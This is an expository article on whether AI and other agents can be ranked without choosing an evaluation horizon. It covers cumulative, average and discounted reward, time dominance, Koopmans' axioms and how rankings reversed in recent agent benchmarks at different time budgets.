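# Whether agent success can be defined without specifying a time horizon

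## What it means to rank agents, and where time enters

An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a firm, an animal, a player in a game or a computer program. Ranking two agents means reducing a long run of good and bad results for each to a single comparison. Many of the usual ways of doing this count results only up to a chosen step. The choice of step can decide the winner, because one agent may lead after ten steps and the other after a thousand. Economists, game theorists, operations researchers and computer scientists have all studied whether agents can be ranked without choosing such a stopping point.

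### Agents, policies and reward streams

The standard model separates the agent from its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the step yields a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, define a policy as a rule that picks an action after every history the agent could have observed. A policy therefore covers many situations that never occur. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat two policies as equally good if they produce the same histories with the same probabilities, even if they differ in states that neither reaches. On this view, how good an agent is depends only on what its policy leads to in a particular environment.

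When rewards depend on chance, the judge uses the expected reward at each step, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards. The sequence r₁, r₂, r₃, … is the agent's reward stream. The sum of its first T terms is the cumulative total S_T, and T is the evaluation horizon.

Two simple agents show the difficulty. Agent A earns 1 at every step. Agent B earns nothing for the first n steps, perhaps because it is learning or building something, and 2 at every step after that. After T steps, A's total is T, while B's is 0 if T ≤ n and 2(T − n) otherwise. B leads when 2(T − n) > T, that is, when T > 2n. For n = 10, the totals are as follows:

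| T | A's total | B's total | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | A |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | tie |
| 21 | 21 | 22 | B |
| 100 | 100 | 180 | B |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,980 | B |

Each agent behaves the same way in every row; only the judge's T changes. Choosing a very large T does not solve this problem, because for any T, a version of B with n greater than T/2 is still behind A at time T and will pass it later.

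Adding up the whole infinite stream doesn't help either, because both totals are infinite, and Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) rule out comparing infinite values in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. They trace two classic ways around this. In 1960, Howard examined the average reward, the limit of S_T divided by T as T grows. A's average is 1. B's running average is 2 − 2n/T, which tends to 2 however large n is, so B ranks higher.

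The other way is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Bellman studied this method in 1957 and Blackwell took it up in 1962. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1), and the sum stays finite. A's discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) and B's is 2γⁿ/(1 − γ). With n = 10, A wins by 10 to about 7 when γ = 0.9, but B wins by about 23.9 to 20 when γ = 0.95.

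### Four meanings of "horizon"

Boutilier and colleagues use "horizon" for the number of steps over which a judge evaluates a course of action, the T of the table. They distinguish finite, infinite and indefinite horizons. In the indefinite case, the agent works until it reaches a goal, and nobody can say beforehand how many steps that will take. Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that people often don't know even a finite lifetime in advance, because how long they are willing to let an agent run depends on how well it performs.

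An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it chooses. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Agent Design Space*, gives the example of a dog, which will turn and run when called for a reward a little later but plausibly does not act for anything a few months off, whereas people do. The agent's planning horizon can differ from the judge's evaluation horizon. With n = 10, an agent that looks 15 steps ahead at the start will prefer A's course (15 against 10), while a judge who counts to 1,000 steps will prefer B's.

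Formulas often use the same letter, H, for the length of an episode and for how far ahead the agent plans. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) separates these two meanings of a finite horizon. If H is the length of the episode, the best action in a given state may change as time runs out. If H is the planning depth, the agent plans H steps ahead again at every step, so it follows the same rule throughout. Kaelbling and colleagues (1996), in *Models of Optimal Behavior*, call this receding-horizon control.

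Discounting also implies a time horizon. The weights never reach zero, so every step counts, but the early steps have most of the total weight. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps it takes to accumulate half of the total weight, which is 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and 14 for γ = 0.95. B's delay of 10 steps lies between the two, which is why the ranking reversed.

The "time horizon" in reports on AI systems is a different concept and has no bearing on how long a judge should count. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task that a system completes with a likelihood of 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human would need.

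### Four ways to do without one

When a judge compares agents, "without a horizon" can mean at least four different requirements, and the same pair of agents can meet one and fail another.

The strictest requirement is that the verdict be the same at every T. An agent that earns 2 at every step beats A, which earns 1, by this standard. So does an agent that earns 3 at odd steps and nothing at even ones, because its totals of 3, 3, 6, 6, 9 are always ahead of A's 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, even though it earns less than A at every even step. A and B don't meet the requirement, and neither does any pair in which one agent falls behind early in order to pull ahead later.

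A more lenient requirement is that the verdict be the same at every sufficiently large T. B now beats A, because B leads permanently from step 2n + 1 onwards. Bowling and colleagues build their account of goals on this idea. They define one policy as at least as good as another if there is some number N such that its histories are at least as good at every length from N upwards. They present this as one simple way of handling infinite sequences, and name others. The judge does not have to choose N, but N depends on the pair of agents, and no single N works for every version of B. Sometimes no such N exists. If one agent earns 2 at every step, and a rival earns 3 at the first step and then alternates between 0 and 4, their totals are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 3, 3, 7, 7, 11, 11, and the lead keeps switching at every step for ever.

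A judge may instead compute the verdict from the whole infinite stream, as the average reward does. For A and B this gives the same answer as the eventual lead. Bowling and colleagues prove that if both averages exist and one is higher, the agent with the higher average is ahead in total from some step on, because the running averages can no longer cross once each is closer to its limit than half the gap between the limits. An eventual lead does not guarantee a higher average, however. If A received a single extra 1 at the first step, the improved A would lead the original at every T, yet both would average 1. In the alternating example both agents average 2, so they tie on average reward, while the eventual lead gives no verdict. The discounted total also uses the whole stream, but its verdict on A and B depends on γ, so a formula that covers infinitely many steps can still have a time scale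 built into it.

The remaining sense concerns a guarantee that holds at every T at once, and it limits a loss rather than picking a winner. The usual measure is regret, the reward an agent has lost up to step T compared with a stated benchmark. With A as the benchmark, B's regret rises to n at step n, then falls to zero by step 2n, so B is never more than n behind A. No such limit holds for A, because after step 2n its shortfall against B is T − 2n, which grows without bound. For someone who does not know when the counting will stop, this is a reason to favour B, provided they can bear a loss of n, which is everything A has earned if the counting stops at step n.

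### Gaps in a ranking, and two axioms

Leaving two agents unranked is different from ranking them equal. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana is a judgement, whereas having no preference between them is the absence of one. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair and incomplete if it leaves some pairs uncompared. The every-T test leaves A and B uncompared, and a small bonus shows that this does not make them equal. If they were equal, giving A one extra unit at the first step should make it the better agent. But A still leads early and B still leads later, and the tie only moves from step 2n to step 2n + 1. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2017) uses preorders, which are rankings that must be transitive (if X is at least as good as Y and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z) but may leave some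 pairs uncompared.

Time neutrality, which economists call finite anonymity, is one of two conditions that matter a great deal once streams are infinite. It requires that swapping the rewards of two steps leave a stream equally good, so 5, 0, 1, 1, 1, … is as good as 0, 5, 1, 1, 1, …. Discounting violates this condition because, at γ = 0.9, the 5 is worth 5 at the first step and 4.5 at the second. A fixed horizon T also violates it, but only when a swap moves a reward across the horizon, because a reward at step T counts in full and the same reward at step T + 1 counts for nothing.

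Not everyone wants time neutrality. Hutter objects that the plain total gives an agent the same score whether its high rewards come early or late. Boutilier and colleagues report the economist's argument that a reward earned sooner is worth more if the agent can invest it. But that argument is about what a reward can produce, and a judge could just as well count the proceeds as later rewards and leave the weights unchanged.

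Sensitivity, which economists call strong Pareto, requires that a reward stream count as better if the reward rises at one step and falls at none. So 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, … must rank above 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …. This requirement is hard to object to, but average reward fails it. As *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes, changing finitely many rewards does not change the average over an infinite stream.

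### Whether rewards can be added

Everything so far assumes that the rewards come with the problem and that it makes sense to add them. Boutilier and colleagues give examples where adding them does not make sense, using an office robot that fetches mail and tidies a laboratory. Its user may want the laboratory tidy as soon as possible after nine in the morning, or may insist that mail never wait more than ten minutes. The value of a step then depends on the time of day or on how long something has been going on, and a reward based only on the robot's present situation does not capture this. Including the time and the length of the wait in the description of the state makes it possible to add rewards again, but the model becomes clumsier and has many more states.

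Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what the assumption requires. They start with preferences between histories, without rewards, and ask when a sum of rewards would reproduce them. Four standard axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness, are enough to give every history a numerical value, but they add a fifth to split that value into rewards that each depend only on the latest observation and action. Without discounting, the fifth axiom concerns two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. One yields either a good history with an extra step in front or a bad history alone. The other yields either the bad history with the same extra step in front or the good history alone. The extra step is equally likely in both lotteries, and so is each history. The lotteries differ only in which history the extra step would delay, and the axiom requires indifference between the two lotteries.

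The judge's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues as h can be written as u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor that lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. The preferences therefore determine how much delay matters. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that a plain sum of rewards suffices only if the preferences also obey an additivity axiom, and that otherwise the agent may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

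*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions the completeness axiom. A single numerical reward can express only goals whose outcomes are all comparable. The gap in the ranking of A and B has a different source. Every reward in that example is an ordinary number and any two finite totals can be compared, but the every-T test still does not rank the two agents.

If rewards cannot be added, S_T is undefined, and so are the average reward, the discounted total and regret. The first two demands still apply. Suppose a judge can say only which of two histories of the same length is preferable, perhaps because the goal only ranks states of the world. The judge can still ask whether the answer is the same at every length, or at every length from some point on. Bowling and colleagues define preference between policies this way before they introduce any reward.

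## How rankings reverse when the evaluation period changes

The differences between two agents' rewards are enough to determine which agent is ahead. Subtracting one agent's reward from the other's at every step gives the difference stream d₁, d₂, d₃, …. The sum of its first T terms is the lead, L_T, and the agent that is ahead changes whenever L_T changes sign. Economists compare investments in the same way. In *Ranking investment projects*, Foster and Mitra (2003) subtract one project's yearly returns from another's and call the result the net project.

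A change of sign in the difference stream does not immediately change the leader. In the earlier example, the late starter B outearns the steady agent A from step n + 1 but does not take the lead until step 2n + 1.

### A leader that changes twice

Suppose agent X earns rewards of 0, 5 and 0 in its first three steps, agent Y earns 1, 0 and 6, and the two earn the same from then on. X's total reward minus Y's is −1 after one step, 4 after two, and −2 after three or more. Y is therefore ahead at T = 1, X at T = 2, and Y again at every later T.

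If the judge discounts, the leader also changes twice as the discount factor γ increases. X's discounted lead is −1 + 5γ − 6γ² = −(1 − 2γ)(1 − 3γ), which is zero at γ = 1/3 and γ = 1/2. X is ahead between these values, and Y is ahead outside them.

| How the judge counts | X's lead | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | −1 | Y |
| T = 2 | 4 | X |
| T = 3 or more | −2 | Y |
| γ = 0.2 | −0.24 | Y |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.04 | X |
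| γ = 0.9 | −1.36 | Y |

At γ = 0.2, the first step carries four fifths of the total weight, and there Y earns 1 and X earns nothing. As γ rises, X's 5 at the second step puts X ahead, and then Y's 6 at the third step puts Y ahead again. A very impatient judge and a very patient one therefore both prefer Y, while a judge in between prefers X. Foster and Mitra point to the same pattern in the "reswitching" debate in capital theory, which concerned projects whose ranking reverses twice as the interest rate changes.

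X's advantage is much smaller under discounting. At T = 2 it leads by 4, but its discounted lead is never more than 1/24, which it reaches at γ = 5/12. A two-step horizon excludes Y's 6, but any discount factor that gives substantial weight to X's 5 also gives some weight to Y's later 6.

### How often the leader can change

Descartes' rule for polynomials limits how many times a ranking can reverse as the discount factor γ changes. *Descartes' Rule of Signs* (Levin, 2002) states that a polynomial cannot have more positive roots than sign changes among its nonzero coefficients, and that any shortfall is a multiple of two. For streams of finite length, the discounted lead is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the terms of the difference stream, and the leader can change only where that polynomial is zero. The difference stream for X and Y changes sign twice, from −1 to 5 and from 5 to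 −6, so the leader can change at most twice as γ rises from 0 to 1.

The true number of reversals can be lower than the bound. Foster and Mitra give the difference stream 2, −5, 5, which also has two sign changes. The cumulative lead after each step is 2, −3 and 2, so the leader changes twice as T grows. The discounted lead, 2 − 5γ + 5γ², has a minimum of 0.75 at γ = 1/2, so the same agent is ahead at every discount factor.

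The leader never changes more often as γ rises than it does as T grows. This is because the discounted lead equals (1 − γ)(L₁ + L₂γ + L₃γ² + …), a weighted average of the leads at all horizons, and Descartes' rule also holds for infinite sums of this kind. There can therefore be no more reversals in γ than sign changes in L_T. The engineering text *Rate of Return Analysis*, by Blank and Tarquin, gives a special case called Norstrom's criterion: if a project's cumulative cash flow starts negative and changes sign only once, there is a single positive rate of return. B's lead over A also starts negative and changes sign only once, and for n = 10 the one reversal comes at γ ≈ 0.933.

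Trying several discount factors is a poor test of whether a ranking depends on the horizon. For example, if the first agent's reward minus the second's is 2, −5 and 5 over three steps, the first agent ranks higher at every discount factor, even though the second is 3 ahead after two steps.

### An explorer and an exploiter

Reversals are common when one agent spends time learning and the other does not. Suppose one option is known to give an average reward of 0.6 per try. A second option averages either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and it takes ten tries to find out which. One agent, the exploiter, always takes the known option. The other, the explorer, tries the unknown option ten times and then stays with whichever option is better.

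During its ten tries of the unknown option, the explorer expects to earn (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 a step, 0.1 less than the exploiter. Afterwards it earns 0.9 a step if the unknown option turned out well and 0.6 if it did not, an average of 0.75. On average, it is 1 behind after ten steps and then gains 0.15 a step on the exploiter, so it needs seven more steps to get ahead.

| T | Explorer's lead if the option pays 0.9 | If it pays 0.1 | Expected lead |
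|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |
| 16 | 4.8 | −5.0 | −0.1 |
| 17 | 5.1 | −5.0 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 30.0 | −5.0 | 12.5 |

The two middle columns contain no reversal. The explorer leads from the first step if the unknown option is good and trails throughout if it is bad. Only the average changes sign, because the lead in the good case keeps growing while the deficit in the bad case stays at 5 after step 10. A judge therefore has to choose T only when ranking the two agents without knowing which option is better.

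The step at which the explorer takes the lead depends heavily on how much the known option pays. If it paid 0.7, the explorer would lead from T = 31, and if it paid 0.8, from T = 71. With discounting, the original explorer needs a γ above about 0.912 to come out ahead. Work on learning agents usually measures the reward lost to exploring as regret.

An agent that knows when the evaluation will end can adapt its behaviour. The ten tries are worth making only if at least 17 steps remain, so the best first action depends on T. This makes the results of real tests with a time limit harder to interpret.

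### Ahead at every horizon

The strongest verdict that needs no horizon comes from the every-T test, which an agent passes if its cumulative return is never below the other's at any horizon T and is above it at least once. Foster and Mitra compare two projects with returns of −2, 2, 3, 4, 3 and −6, 3, 4, 6, 2. The second earns more in three of the five periods, but the first is never behind in cumulative return, with leads of 4, 3, 2, 0 and 1.

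Foster and Mitra prove that this verdict amounts to agreement among all judges who discount, at a constant rate or not, as long as each gives every step less weight than the one before. With weights w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0, the weighted sum of the differences equals L₁(w₁ − w₂) + L₂(w₂ − w₃) + … + Lₙwₙ. Each lead is multiplied by a positive number, so the sum is positive if no lead is negative and at least one is positive. For the converse, they consider a judge whose weights stay close to 1 up to step T and then drop close to 0. This judge in effect counts only the first T steps, so being behind at a single T is enough to break the agreement.

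Bøhren and Hansen published an analogous result in 1980, and Ekern developed the idea in 1981 under the name "time dominance". They adapted it from stochastic dominance, a way of ranking gambles without knowing exactly how a person feels about risk. Dietz and Matei's *Spaces for agreement* (2013) illustrates its appeal with climate policy. People disagree about how to discount the distant benefits of cutting emissions, partly on ethical grounds, and Dietz and Matei do not expect this to be settled soon. They therefore look for choices that people with different discount functions would still agree on.

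The number of pairs that can be ranked depends on how many kinds of judge have to agree. Each example in the table below meets the condition in its own row but fails the one in the row above.

| Judges who must agree | Condition on the difference stream | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive weights | Never negative at any step | 1, 0, 2 |
| Any falling weights | Lead never negative at any T | 4, −1, −1, −2, 1 |
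| Falling weights whose drops get smaller | Running sum of the leads never negative before the last step, and final lead not negative | 2, −3, 2 |
| One constant γ, whatever its value | Discounted lead positive for every γ between 0 and 1 | 2, −5, 5 |

The third row is Dietz and Matei's class of decreasing, convex discount functions, which includes discounting at a constant rate and hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls with delay. For the last row, Foster and Mitra give a test that needs only addition. The test first turns the stream 2, −5, 5 into three weighted sums: the first term (2), twice the first plus the second (−1), and the total (2). It then keeps the two outer numbers and puts the sums of neighbouring numbers between them, giving 2, 1, 1, 2. Once no number is negative, the same agent is ahead at every γ. If that agent is ahead at every γ, repeating the addition eventually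 leaves no negative numbers, although the stream 1, −6, 10, 1 takes many rounds.

Ranking one agent above another only when it is ahead at every horizon T still leaves many pairs unranked. With two steps, a pair is unranked when one agent leads after the first step and the other overtakes it in the second. If every direction of the reward differences (d₁, d₂) is equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time, whereas requiring higher rewards at both steps would leave half of all pairs unranked. If the differences are independent draws from one continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero, the chance that the same agent leads at every horizon up to T is 2·C(2T, T)/4^T, by a standard result on random walks, where C(2T, T) is the number of ways to choose T items out of 2T. The share of unranked pairs therefore rises from 25% for two steps to 65% for ten and 89% for a hundred. These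 figures assume evenly matched agents. If one agent earns more on average, its chance of leading at every horizon does not shrink to zero as the stream gets longer.

The condition also lets very small differences block a verdict. A deficit of one unit at the first step is enough, whatever happens later. Dietz and Matei discuss the same problem for risk. Ordinary stochastic dominance cannot rank a 99% chance of a million dollars, with fifty cents otherwise, above one dollar for certain, since somebody might care about nothing beyond the first dollar. They adopt a remedy from Leshno and Levy, which tolerates a violation if it is small compared with the whole gap between the two prospects. For A and B, the size of that gap depends on the horizon. With n = 10, B's deficits over the first 19 steps add up to 100, which is about 0.02% of the whole gap if the judge counts to step 1,000 and 65% if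 the judge counts to step 30.

Partial agreement among the judges can be enough to settle a ranking. Foster and Mitra compare a project with returns of −6 and 8 to one with returns of −2 and 3. The order changes at a discount factor of γ = 0.8. If everyone accepts that the discount rate lies between 1% and 25%, which puts γ between 0.80 and 0.99, everyone prefers the first project. They would also all prefer it if they agreed to count returns over at least two steps.

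### Reversals in measured performance

Researchers have measured such reversals by testing AI systems at several time budgets. Most of these tests record an agent's best result so far instead of a sum of rewards. The difference stream still applies if each improvement on the previous best counts as a reward, because the rewards then add up to the best result so far.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, was an early comparison of AI agents and human experts over different time periods. It used seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering and included 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The experts made some progress in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. With two hours in total per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly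 ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures don't describe current agents.

The comparison used best-of-k, which means making k separate attempts and keeping the best score. Each human attempt lasted eight hours, so the 32-hour figure represents the best of four attempts, mostly by different people. It does not show what one expert would achieve in 32 hours of continuous work.

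Picking the best of several attempts raises the score even if the agent learns nothing between attempts. If n + m attempts are drawn independently from one distribution without ties, each is equally likely to be the best. The best of n therefore beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), which is 80% for four attempts against one. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a baseline. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, ten times as many attempts are worth exactly 400 points. Only an agent that improves faster than this gains more from extra time than it would from repeatedly starting afresh and keeping the best result.

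Best-of-k scoring also assumes that someone can tell which attempt is best. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 AI models on engineering tasks with hidden test cases. Choosing among eight attempts by their scores on the visible cases gave only about half the gain of choosing by their scores on the hidden ones. A reported best-of-k score can therefore be higher than the score a user would get.

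How the time is divided also affects the score, and the evidence on whether splitting it helps is mixed. Cole and colleagues gave two models either one full-length run or two half-length runs, and submitted whichever half-length run had the better visible score. The single long run won by 5.7 points out of 100. Liu and colleagues found the reverse for another model on a packing puzzle, where three sessions sharing 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) beat a single session of that size. They say splitting helps only once a session has passed the point where its gains fall below the 400-point yardstick. A score "at 32 hours" can therefore come from one long run or from several shorter ones.

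Later comparisons with people show a similar pattern at a higher level of performance. Anthropic gave its models a timed take-home test that more than 1,000 job applicants had completed. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the strongest applicants within the time limit, but humans could do better with unlimited time. The model outscored every applicant when it made several attempts and submitted the best (best-of-k), according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*.

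Liu and colleagues compared two newer agents with the contestants of a past programming contest lasting several days. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off, and the top ten humans overtook them within days. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study rated the agents only up to 72 hours and extrapolated their curves beyond that, and because it chose the ten people by final rank, which favours contestants who improved late. It is also the study's only comparison that measures time the same way for people and agents.

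The clearest recent reversal is between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Cole and colleagues ran six models on 26 engineering tasks with full time allowances of 4 to 18 hours, setting limits that ranged from 1/128 of the allowance to all of it. Astra led Fable by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth, the two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by about 10 points at the full limit. The GPT models gained roughly 5 points from each doubling of the time, while the Claude models' gain per doubling grew from about 2 points to about 10. Fable beat Astra on at most 4 tasks at a sixteenth of the time and on 16 at the full limit. At least 12 tasks therefore moved in its favour, so this reversal, unlike the explorer's, is not just a product of averaging.

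*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao et al., 2026) found a similar change on 25 AI infrastructure optimisation tasks, with budgets of 12 or 24 hours. Astra led overall after a quarter of the budget and Claude Opus 5.5 after half. Each model ran only once per task, so luck may account for some of the order. However, in 51 of the 150 runs, the agent set a new best after going at least a quarter of the budget without one.

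Hu and colleagues read the scores at different moments of the same run, which is what changing T means for A and B. Cole and colleagues instead started new runs with a different limit, and an agent that is told its limit may behave differently from the start. When they tested this on an aircraft design task, Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher with a stated limit of eight hours than with four, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous* (2026) describes a similar effect in an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose results at the same elapsed time varied considerably with the total time it was given. According to the paper, this is because the agent explores more or less depending on its time limit. The effect did not appear in GLM-5.3, which worked for about as long and scored about the same on the aircraft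 task whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen.

Whether the ranking reverses can also depend on the unit used to measure the evaluation period. When Cole and colleagues count tokens instead of hours, Astra leads at every token count its runs reach. Fable overtakes it only by using more tokens, about 211 million per attempt at the full limit compared with Astra's 89 million. When they count money, a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scores highest from about $0.33 to about $50 per attempt.

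## Discounting as a hidden choice of horizon

Discounting can rank agents over an infinite stream of rewards without an explicit stopping point, because the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … is finite if rewards are bounded. But this sum is a weighted average of the cumulative totals at all possible stopping points, and γ determines the weight of each.

The formula dates from a 1937 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who did not use it to avoid a final date. As Fievet explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (2021), Samuelson wanted to measure how much utility a person gets from income. He imagined someone who spreads a sum of money over a period from time 0 to time b, and he assumed that this person maximises

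∫₀ᵇ U(x(t)) e^(−πt) dt,

where x(t) is the spending at time t, U is its utility and π is the discount rate. Samuelson thus used a discount rate and a fixed end together. He also called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such an integral.

### Koopmans' axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave discounting a less arbitrary foundation by deriving impatience, the preference for good things sooner, instead of assuming it. He started with a ranking of infinite streams of outcomes, such as yearly consumption, and showed that a few simple conditions on the ranking imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out Koopmans's revised conditions from 1972, which apply to a complete and transitive ranking of bounded streams.

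| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A small change in the outcomes never moves a stream far in the ranking | A continuous numerical scale for outcomes |
| First-step sensitivity | Changing the first outcome alone can make a stream better or worse | Rules out γ = 1, and rankings that depend only on the distant future |
| Independence | Trade-offs between the first two steps do not depend on what comes later | Makes it possible to add up the values of the steps |
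| Stationarity | If two streams begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving the rest one step earlier keeps their order | Gives every step the same scale, multiplied by one constant factor per step |
| Monotonicity | A stream that is at least as good at every step is at least as good overall | Rules out γ above 1 |

The 1960 list included the existence of a best and a worst stream instead of monotonicity. Koopmans called the condition in the second row "sensitivity", but it is much weaker than strong Pareto, which is also a sensitivity axiom.

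The axiomatization depends mostly on independence and stationarity, and both are open to doubt. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, describe a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes having the same meal two nights running. The value of tonight's pizza then depends on last night's dinner, which independence does not allow. According to Lauwers, independence is an unrealistic assumption made to simplify the mathematics. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, stationarity requires someone who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow to also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

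Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) closed technical gaps in Koopmans' own treatment in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. Their proof also shows how the axioms work together. It starts with streams that stay constant from some step onwards. Independence means that trade-offs between steps 1 and 2 do not depend on the rest of the stream. Stationarity extends this to steps 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and so on. Together with continuity, this is enough to write the value of a stream as a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … plus a term for the constant tail.

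Stationarity also means that delaying streams by one step, behind the same first outcome, must not change their ranking. The functions V₂, V₃, … must therefore rank the delayed streams as V₁, V₂, … ranked the original ones. This is possible only if each function is the previous one multiplied by the same positive constant γ, so the functions are u, γu, γ²u, and so on.

γ must also be below 1. Let R(a) be the value of receiving the outcome a forever. Removing the first step leaves the same stream delayed by one step, so R(a) = u(a) + γR(a). If γ were 1, u(a) would have to be zero for every outcome, which contradicts first-step sensitivity. If γ were above 1, R(a) = u(a)/(1 − γ) would fall as u(a) rises, which violates monotonicity. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this second case to preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime.

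So anyone who accepts the axioms must discount, but the axioms allow every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Lauwers quotes calculations by Fleurbaey and Zuber that show how much the choice matters. To be worthwhile, a dollar invested today must return about $16 in 200 years at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, and about $206 at 2.7%. Over a thousand years, the required returns are roughly $1.1 million and $372 billion.

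Some theorists doubt that a single constant γ is justified. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from seven axioms for an agent making sequential decisions. One of them requires that a plan judged best before an action is still judged best after it. The axioms lead to a discount factor that may depend on the agent's state and action. It may exceed 1 for a while, provided that the weight on later rewards shrinks in the long run. In one example, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. The paper assigns values to the possible walks that look reasonable, but no constant discount factor can reproduce them if each move has one fixed reward.

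### A random stopping point

The horizon hidden in a discounted sum becomes visible if the evaluation can stop by chance. Suppose that after each step it ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agents have done. Let N be the last step that counts. The evaluation reaches step t only if it has survived t − 1 chances to end, so the probability of reaching step t is γ^(t−1). The reward at step t adds to the total only in that case. The expected cumulative total is therefore

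E[S_N] = r₁·P(N ≥ 1) + r₂·P(N ≥ 2) + r₃·P(N ≥ 3) + … = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

which is the discounted sum. Rearranging the terms in this way is valid because the rewards are bounded and the average stopping point, 1/(1 − γ), is finite. Dewanto and Gallagher credit the identity to Puterman (1994).

A judge who discounts at γ = 0.95 thus ranks agents exactly like a judge who adds up rewards without discounting and stops after 20 steps on average. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives a mean lifetime of 19 periods for the same discount factor because it numbers the first period zero. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies the idea to an industrial process with hourly control and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. The corresponding γ is about 0.999998, much closer to 1 than the 0.9 or 0.99 common in textbook examples.

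The identity concerns expected totals, which can favour an agent that is usually behind. In the example of the steady agent A and the late starter B, B earns nothing for ten steps and leads only from step 21. At γ = 0.95, the evaluation has a 36% chance of lasting that long. A has a 62% chance of finishing ahead, and there is a 2% chance of a tie. B still wins under discounting because its lead is large in the rare long evaluations. A judge who wanted the agent more likely to be ahead at the end would choose A.

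A judge may discount for reasons other than a belief that the task will end. Dewanto and Gallagher list several, including inflation, interest and a plain preference for early rewards. Whatever the reason, the ranking is the same as if the task ended at a random time.

If discounting represents a real chance that the task will end, that chance must not depend on what the agents do. Suppose two agents each earn 1 per step while their machines are running, but one machine has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step and the other has a 5% chance. Their expected totals are 100 and 20. A judge who looks only at the reward per step and applies one discount factor to both would rank them equal. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that discounting may be inaccurate in such cases. Including breakdowns in the description of the environment solves the problem, because the agents' expected rewards then fall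 at different rates.

The argument does not need a constant risk of stopping. Take any discount weights that start at w₁ = 1, decrease at every step and have a finite sum. If the evaluation reaches step t with probability w_t, it ends at step T with probability w_T − w_(T+1), and

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + … = (w₁ − w₂)S₁ + (w₂ − w₃)S₂ + (w₃ − w₄)S₃ + ….

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) states the same correspondence in continuous time, where the discount function is the probability that the process has not yet ended.

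This formula, applied to the difference between two agents, underlies Foster and Mitra's result that one agent wins under all falling weights exactly when it is never behind and is ahead for at least one T. The formula now multiplies each lead L_T by the probability of stopping at T, and the result extends to infinite streams with bounded rewards.

### How far ahead a discounted sum reaches

Hutter calls the apparent absence of a horizon under discounting an illusion. After h steps, a share γ^h of the total weight remains. The effective horizon is the h at which this share equals one half, h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which the table rounds up to whole steps.

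| γ | Steps with half of the weight | Steps with 90% of the weight | Average stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 230 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2,302 | 1,000 |

Under a constant discount rate, the effective horizon never changes. After a million steps at γ = 0.95, half of the remaining weight still falls on the next 14 steps. Hutter objects that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, five steps are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

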